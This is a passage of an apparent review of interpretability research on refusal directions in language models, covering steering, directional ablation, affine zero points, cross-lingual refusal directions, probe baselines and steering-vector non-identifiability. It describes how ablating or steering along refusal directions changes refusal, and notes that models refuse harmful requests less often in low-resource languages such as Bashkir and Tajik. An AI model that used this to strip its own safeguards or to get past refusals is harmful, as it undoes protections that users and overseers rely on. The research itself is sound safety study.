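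In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or unsupported requests. This partly explains why Zhao and colleagues, whose categories all concerned safety, found similar refusal directions across different risks.

Joad and colleagues then steered three models along each direction and tested them on 100 requests that they should refuse and 100 that they should answer. The researchers had selected the requests so that, without steering, the models refused half of each group. The table gives the percentage of refusals after steering, first for requests that the model should refuse and then for those it should answer.

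| Direction from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with crime | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Incomplete questions | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

No direction made the models much better at deciding what to refuse. Across all 11 directions and three models, the share of correct decisions stayed between 47.5 and 53.5 per cent. At the steering strengths used, most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, so these figures alone are not strong evidence of a common mechanism. But Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, although the directions for requests unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

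The wording of the refusals did differ. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and several of the safety directions produced warnings about illegality or harm.

Directions can differ this much and still have the same effect on refusal if they share one component. Suppose the directions for two kinds of request are c + s₁ and c + s₂, where c, s₁ and s₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. The cosine similarity between the two is

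(c + s₁)·(c + s₂) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

which is in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Adding either vector moves the activation by the same amount along c. If later layers use c to decide whether to refuse and the s's to choose the wording, the refusal rate will be the same and the style will differ. Removing the first direction from c + s₂ takes away only half of c, so it should affect the second kind of refusal less than its own. Joad and colleagues did find that removing the direction for one kind of refusal carried over poorly to other kinds.

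They also found more direct evidence of a shared component. Using sparse autoencoders, they identified a small set of features that responded to most kinds of refused request, and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds. They reconstructed each direction from the features most associated with refusal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97.

However, the shared component need not represent refusal itself. For ten of the 11 directions, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average of the same set of ordinary requests. If the averages for two kinds of refused request and for the ordinary requests are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. This would be true even if the two kinds of request had nothing in common except being different from ordinary ones. The steering results show that moving in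 these directions leads to refusal, but part of what the directions share may be only this difference from ordinary requests.

### How many dimensions control refusal

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions it takes to control refusal. They tested subspaces with one to five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and looked for the point where adding dimensions no longer improved control.

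For refusals that came from safety training, one dimension was enough. In each model, at least two of the three methods for computing the direction worked. This fits the evidence for cones, because one direction can be sufficient even when many others would also work.

The safety direction had little effect on refusals of harmless questions when the prompt told the model to refuse everything. Wang, Miehling and colleagues therefore computed new subspaces for refusal in general, but even five-dimensional subspaces did not control it reliably. Removing them had little effect on Llama's refusals and made Qwen's text incoherent.

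They interpret this as a sign of a richer geometry, but the way they computed the subspaces could also explain it. For safety refusals, they compared activations on harmful and harmless requests. For general refusals, they compared activations at the end of complete answers that either refused or helped. By then the refusal is already written, so the subspace may capture features of refusal text rather than what causes the model to start refusing. The experiment shows that these five-dimensional subspaces are not enough, but it doesn't rule out that another small subspace would be.

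### The zero point

A direction alone doesn't specify which position along it means "no refusal". Directional ablation sets the position to zero, which makes sense only if zero is the normal position for requests the model answers. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that zero usually isn't the normal position. An affine function, such as the score of a linear probe, is a linear function plus a constant.

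Suppose that harmless requests have an average position of 3 along the refusal direction u, and harmful ones have an average position of 8. The degree of refusal is then

α = (u·x − 3) / (8 − 3)

If the average harmless request sits at position 3 along the refusal direction and the average harmful one at 8, then (x − 3)/5 rescales a position x so that the harmless average is 0 and the harmful average is 1. Ablation sets the position to zero, which rescales to (0 − 3)/5 = −0.6, so it moves the activation past the position of an ordinary harmless request. Addition has a related problem, because adding 5 moves the average harmless request to 8 and the average harmful one to 13, so the result depends on where the activation started.

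Marshall and colleagues tested ten models with an intervention that sets α directly. In Llama 3 8B, this made the refusal rate depend much less on whether the request was harmful than addition alone did. The clearest evidence that the zero point matters came from a recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which produced nonsense after ordinary ablation but coherent text when the researchers accounted for the zero point. Ordinary ablation had worked in many other models, probably because a position of zero is close enough to normal in them.

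The affine account keeps a single refusal direction but changes how to interpret ablation. A model may behave strangely after ablation because an activation is outside its normal range, rather than because the model lacks something it needs.

### Refusal in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction depends on the language of the request. They translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages and computed a difference-in-means direction for each language. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, these directions were roughly parallel. Adding the direction from English, German or Thai also increased refusals in the other languages.

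Harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In the Llama model, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. A model can therefore have almost the same refusal direction in two languages but not place harmful requests as far along it in one of them.

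Yoruba was the exception, where the models refused far fewer harmful requests to begin with and adding a refusal direction had less effect than in the other languages. Wang and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little training data.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the analysis in Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Yoruba for comparison. Only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. The Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the English direction, and the Tajik and Yoruba directions also diverged substantially from it. The separation between harmful and harmless requests followed a similar pattern, with silhouette scores of 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir.

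These comparisons use layer 30, where Ivanova had extracted the English direction. But the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25, so a cosine near zero at one layer doesn't show that the languages' refusal directions are unrelated.

The directions may also differ because those from Bashkir and Tajik are poor estimates of a refusal direction. The model rarely refuses harmful requests in these languages, so the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests contains little related to refusal. Adding the English direction raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 47 percentage points in Bashkir and 49 in Tajik, which suggests that the model can still use the English direction in both languages. In Belarusian, the rate rose from 76 to 99 per cent.

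Ivanova tested only one model and relied on machine translation. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. Some of the overlap between harmful and harmless requests in Bashkir may therefore come from translation errors.

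## What a successful probe or intervention proves

A probe that beats suitable baselines shows that the activations contain information about a property, and a successful intervention shows that moving the activations along a direction changes the output. A direction can pass both tests without being the one the model normally uses, so the two results together don't establish that the model represents the property along that direction, though researchers often conclude this from either one.

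### Control tasks

Because a probe is trained, its accuracy reflects what it has learned as well as what the activations contain. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech. If "walk" is a verb in both the training and the test sentences, the probe can memorise that "walk" is a verb. It would then score well even if the activations identified the word but contained nothing about grammar.

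*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a baseline for probe accuracy. In a control task, the researcher gives each word a random label, the same at every occurrence, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. One with 93 and 60 per cent has a selectivity of 33 points and is better evidence, despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that, for predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

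A control task gives each word a random label. A probe that learns these labels can apply them to new examples, because the same words appear in the test data. Shuffling the labels of individual examples, as Jalal-Kamali did for clarifying questions, leaves no pattern that could carry over, so it measures how well a probe can do by luck. A control task for a truth probe could give each city a random label and check whether the probe learns those labels as easily as it learns which statements are true.

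The right control depends on what else the probe could rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC exceeded that of these controls by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

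*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that the activations contain nothing that would help with the random labels. Its method, which probes a model by prompting it, reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although it had been the most selective on another test. A random label per word is easier to learn when the activations clearly identify each word, so a high control score may partly reflect the model and not just the probe.

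High selectivity also doesn't show that a probe tracks the target property rather than something correlated with it. Random labels remove the link to both, so a probe that tracks how probable a statement is, rather than whether it is true, could be highly selective on a dataset where the two coincide. High selectivity therefore proves less than some accounts suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

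### Information already in the prompt

Another baseline is a classifier given only the text of the prompt. Garg used one on statements from *The Geometry of Truth*. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used this baseline for 784 factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B could answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. Kazei trained the probes on the activation just before the answer. The strongest text classifiers used the question's wording and, in some cases, its subject and expected difficulty.

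| Property to predict | Best classifier without activations | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the question is about events after the model's training data | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Whether the answer will be correct | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Whether the model will refuse or answer wrongly | 82.0% | 89.4% |

The first probe has the highest accuracy but adds little, because nearly all the questions about recent events name a year. The second adds only 2.4 points, which is within the variation between different splits of the data. The refusal probe gives the best evidence that the activations contain information beyond the question, because its gain of 7.4 points is about four times that variation.

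This result does not hold for all models. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, a probe for correctness beat the text classifiers by 24.9 points in Llama 3.2 3B and by 4.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B. We therefore learn little about what a model represents from a probe's accuracy of 80 or 90 per cent unless we know how well a classifier would do using the text alone.

### Many vectors with the same effect

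Interventions have a similar problem. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that we cannot tell from a steering vector's effect on the output which vector the model itself uses, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and J = (1, 1, 0) lists how much one output changes when each number alone increases by 1. Adding a vector v then changes the output by J·v. The table shows this change for four vectors, on this prompt and on a second prompt where J is (1, 0, 1).

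| Vector added | Cosine with (1, 0, 0) | Effect on first prompt | Effect on second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −1, 0) | 0.89 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 5) | 0.20 | 1 | 6 |
| (−1, 2, 0) | −0.45 | 1 | −1 |

On the first prompt, all four vectors have the same effect, even though two of them are nearly perpendicular to (1, 0, 0) or more than 90 degrees from it. Any two of them differ by a vector that has no effect, such as (1, −1, 0). A real model has a row like J for every token in its vocabulary, and the vectors that have no effect on any logit form the null space. Adding a null-space vector to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged.

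The proof assumes that the researcher steers at one layer, makes changes small enough for the output to respond in proportion, and judges the result by the output alone. It also assumes that the null space is the same for every prompt, but the second prompt in the table separates all four vectors. A model's vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has numbers, so an exact null space need not exist, but Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions have almost no effect in practice.

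To test this, they computed steering vectors for five traits, including sentiment and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and added random vectors perpendicular to them. They scored the resulting text with classifiers, and the average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. In a later test with three sets of prompts, however, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

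However, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved Qwen's logits 85 to 105 per cent as far as steering had, and Llama's 54 to 84 per cent as far, so the perpendicular vectors were far from the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits even more, but replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one. If only that distance mattered, adding would change the logits 0.71 times as much as replacing, and the ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

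So the experiment mainly shows that a classifier for one trait is a coarse measure. Comparing full output probabilities on varied prompts would rule out many vectors that the classifier can't distinguish. Larger steps can also help, because two vectors with the same effect at small sizes may have different effects once the response is no longer proportional to the step size. Activations can provide further evidence. If positive and negative texts differ along (1, 0, 0) and not along (2, −1, 0), the first vector better describes what changes in the model. Difference in means uses this kind of evidence, although it can also include numbers that vary with the property but don't affect the output.

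### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how even directional patching, which inserts values from a real run, can mislead. A direction can combine a component that varies with the property but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but normally stays constant. Patching along this direction then changes the output through a pathway the model was not using.

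Suppose a network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The output therefore equals x and comes entirely from the third number. The first number also equals x, but the output doesn't depend on it. Changing the second number would change the output, but the network always sets it to zero.

The vector u = (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives equal weight to the first two numbers and none to the third. The table shows the results of patching values from the run on x = 5 into the run on x = 1.

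| What is patched | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Position along u | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along u changes the output completely, even though u leaves out the only number the network normally uses. The first number differs between the runs, so their positions along u differ too. Patching removes that difference, which moves the second number away from zero.

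In this example, the direction u also passes the other standard tests, although the network doesn't use it. A probe along u recovers x perfectly, and adding u raises the output. Ablating u changes (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x), which makes the output zero for every input, as if the network had depended on u.

Patching the parts of u separately reveals this error, because neither the first nor the second number has an effect alone. Difference in means also avoids it. The second number stays constant, so its average is the same in both classes, and the difference between the two inputs is (4, 0, 4). Methods that choose a direction by its effect on the output, such as the search that found the most effective sentiment direction, are more prone to the error.

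Makelov and colleagues reported the illusion in language models on two tasks, factual recall and identifying which person in a sentence receives an object. They also presented a case where patching along a direction succeeded because earlier analysis of the model had shown where to look, and they did not conclude that the method is useless.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. If the definition is too broad, failing the test on separate parts is a reason to investigate a direction further, but not enough to reject it. The example above still shows that a complete change in output does not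 establish which pathway the model normally uses.

### The best probe and the best steering vector

In the truth experiments, logistic regression and difference in means classified statements about equally well but steered the 13B model very differently, perhaps partly because the vectors differed in length. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a continuous range of directions,

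w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. With λ = 0 this is the best linear classifier for normally distributed classes with equal covariance. As λ grows, w turns towards δ. In the earlier example with δ = (2, 0) and Σ = [5 4; 4 5], the angle between w and δ is about 39 degrees at λ = 0, 22 degrees at λ = 5 and close to zero for very large λ.

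One study tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare the directions fairly, the study adjusted the strength of each one until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences by the same small amount. Otherwise, a direction could seem more effective just because it disturbed the model more.

The best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the six combinations of model and property. In 59 of 60 cases across ten layers, the direction that steered best was at least as close to the difference in means as the direction that probed best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference in means, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. These results are good evidence that probing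 and steering favour different directions, but weaker evidence about which direction steers best. Sadeghi and Becker limit the result to directions given by this formula, since a trained logistic regression probe may differ.

They then transferred directions between models, using a linear map fitted to activations on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target model's performance above chance. The difference in means kept less of its steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although only three met the researchers' criteria for a clear classification. Directions used to read a property may therefore transfer between models better than directions used to change it.

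### Detecting invented names

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a direction that detects invented entities perfectly but has the wrong effect when used for steering. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented entities, for example the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference-in-means direction also separated them perfectly, but steering with it reduced refusals, so the model invented more answers.

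The researchers also built a refusal direction from the model's output weights. Each token has a list of weights that determines its logit. They averaged the lists for tokens such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracted the average for tokens such as "Yes" and "The". The cosine similarity between this direction and the difference in means was −0.06. A second detection direction, built from the weights of cautious and confident opening words, had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the refusal direction. Steering with this second direction did reduce invented answers as intended, from about 70 to 40 per cent.

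Detection may have been easy for reasons unrelated to what the model can answer. The length of the name's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83 per cent of the questions correctly. Galeone and colleagues reply that one attention head also separated obscure from well-known real entities, with an AUROC of 0.993. But obscure names are also rarer in text, so the separation may partly reflect how common each name is.

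A direction can be useful for steering even when its cosine with the refusal direction is small. When the researchers rotated the second detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction, refusals of plausible-sounding invented facts rose from 13 to 60 per cent. The angle between the two directions was still about 68 degrees, down from about 83, but the component along the refusal direction had tripled from 0.12 to 0.37.

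The cosine also doesn't predict which behaviours respond to steering. Gemma normally wraps data in code formatting, and one direction from the output weights detected this habit and eliminated it when added. None of 100 random directions did so. But the direction computed from activations with and without the formatting was nearly perpendicular to the effective one. If the researchers had compared only those two directions, they would have found a gap between detection and control for this behaviour too.

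### Different directions, the same first word

Kazei found that quite different directions can have the same effect in Qwen3-1.7B. The three directions came from a refusal probe, a sparse autoencoder feature, and a search for the vector that most increased the probability of a refusal's opening words. The angles between them were 50 to 81 degrees. Kazei added each direction at the last token of questions the model had answered wrongly. The table gives the share of 201 answers whose first word became one typical of a refusal, usually "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff".

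| Length of added vector, relative to the activation | Probe | Autoencoder feature | Optimised vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 22% | 40% | 54% |
| 0.30 | 35% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.91 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

All three directions look successful at the largest of these strengths, but at the smaller ones the probe direction is much less efficient. Classification accuracy does not predict this efficiency either. Kazei fitted two probes for refusal, one to activations before the model's final normalisation step and one to activations after it. They were 88.9 and 89.4 per cent accurate, but at 0.9 times the activation's length they changed the first word in 41 and 92 per cent of cases. The difference in means had a cosine of 0.46 with the probe direction and also picked up vocabulary about the present, such as "currently". Kazei classes both as directions derived from the data, and found them less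 effective at changing the first word than the autoencoder feature and the optimised vector, which are closer to the model's output step.

Changing the first word often did not produce a refusal. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the steered model began "As of 2024" and then named the wrong person. Steering with the probe direction made 97 per cent of 30 answers open like refusals, but only 30 per cent were refusals as a whole. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing any activation, produced refusals in 37 per cent of answers. The intervention therefore seems to act mainly on the choice of the first word, and a researcher who measured only that word would have concluded that the intervention controls refusal.

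Pushing in the opposite direction mostly turned refusals into wrong answers rather than revealing correct answers that the model had withheld. Sadeghi and Becker found something similar when they steered three models towards "unknown" on PopQA. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers had varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had repeated the same wrong answer. Steering rarely corrected an error, even when the model had given the right answer in another attempt.

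### Predicting where steering succeeds

A measure closer to the model's output might predict where steering will work, even if a probe's accuracy cannot. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. For each prompt, such as "Paris is the capital of", it checks whether the correct token ("France") already has the highest logit at that layer. The measure is the share of prompts for which it does, and it needs no training.

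Billa tested 24 pairs of categories in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from the many categories that had an accuracy near zero and hardly responded to steering. Among categories with an accuracy above 10 per cent, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

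The measure also helps to choose a layer. In Gemma 2 2B, steering from London towards Paris at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13, the middle of the model, where logit-lens accuracy was zero. Yet a logistic regression probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. That accuracy also needs a baseline. Prompts with the target answer made up only about 1 to 12 per cent of each of the five main prompt sets. If the probe's task was to pick them out, a probe that never predicted the target would have been right at least 88 per cent of the time.

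Billa argues that steering works when the output step turns the added vector into a higher logit for the intended token. This is plausible for late layers, where little computation remains. It explains less about refusal, which Billa could steer from the middle of a small Llama model, because later layers still have to turn the change into words. All the main tests also had single-token answers, whereas sentiment, truthfulness and refusal usually affect a whole reply.

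There were exceptions even for single tokens. The logit lens gave the right pronoun for half of the prompts about gender, but steering towards "she" raised its probability by only 0.012. The vector favoured "she", but the model already gave it a probability of about 0.4, which Billa thinks left little room for improvement. For odd and even numbers, the accuracy was 27 per cent and steering had almost no effect, because the difference in means did not favour the word "odd". It is therefore useful to check which tokens a vector favours before steering, in addition to measuring how well the model's activations predict the answer.
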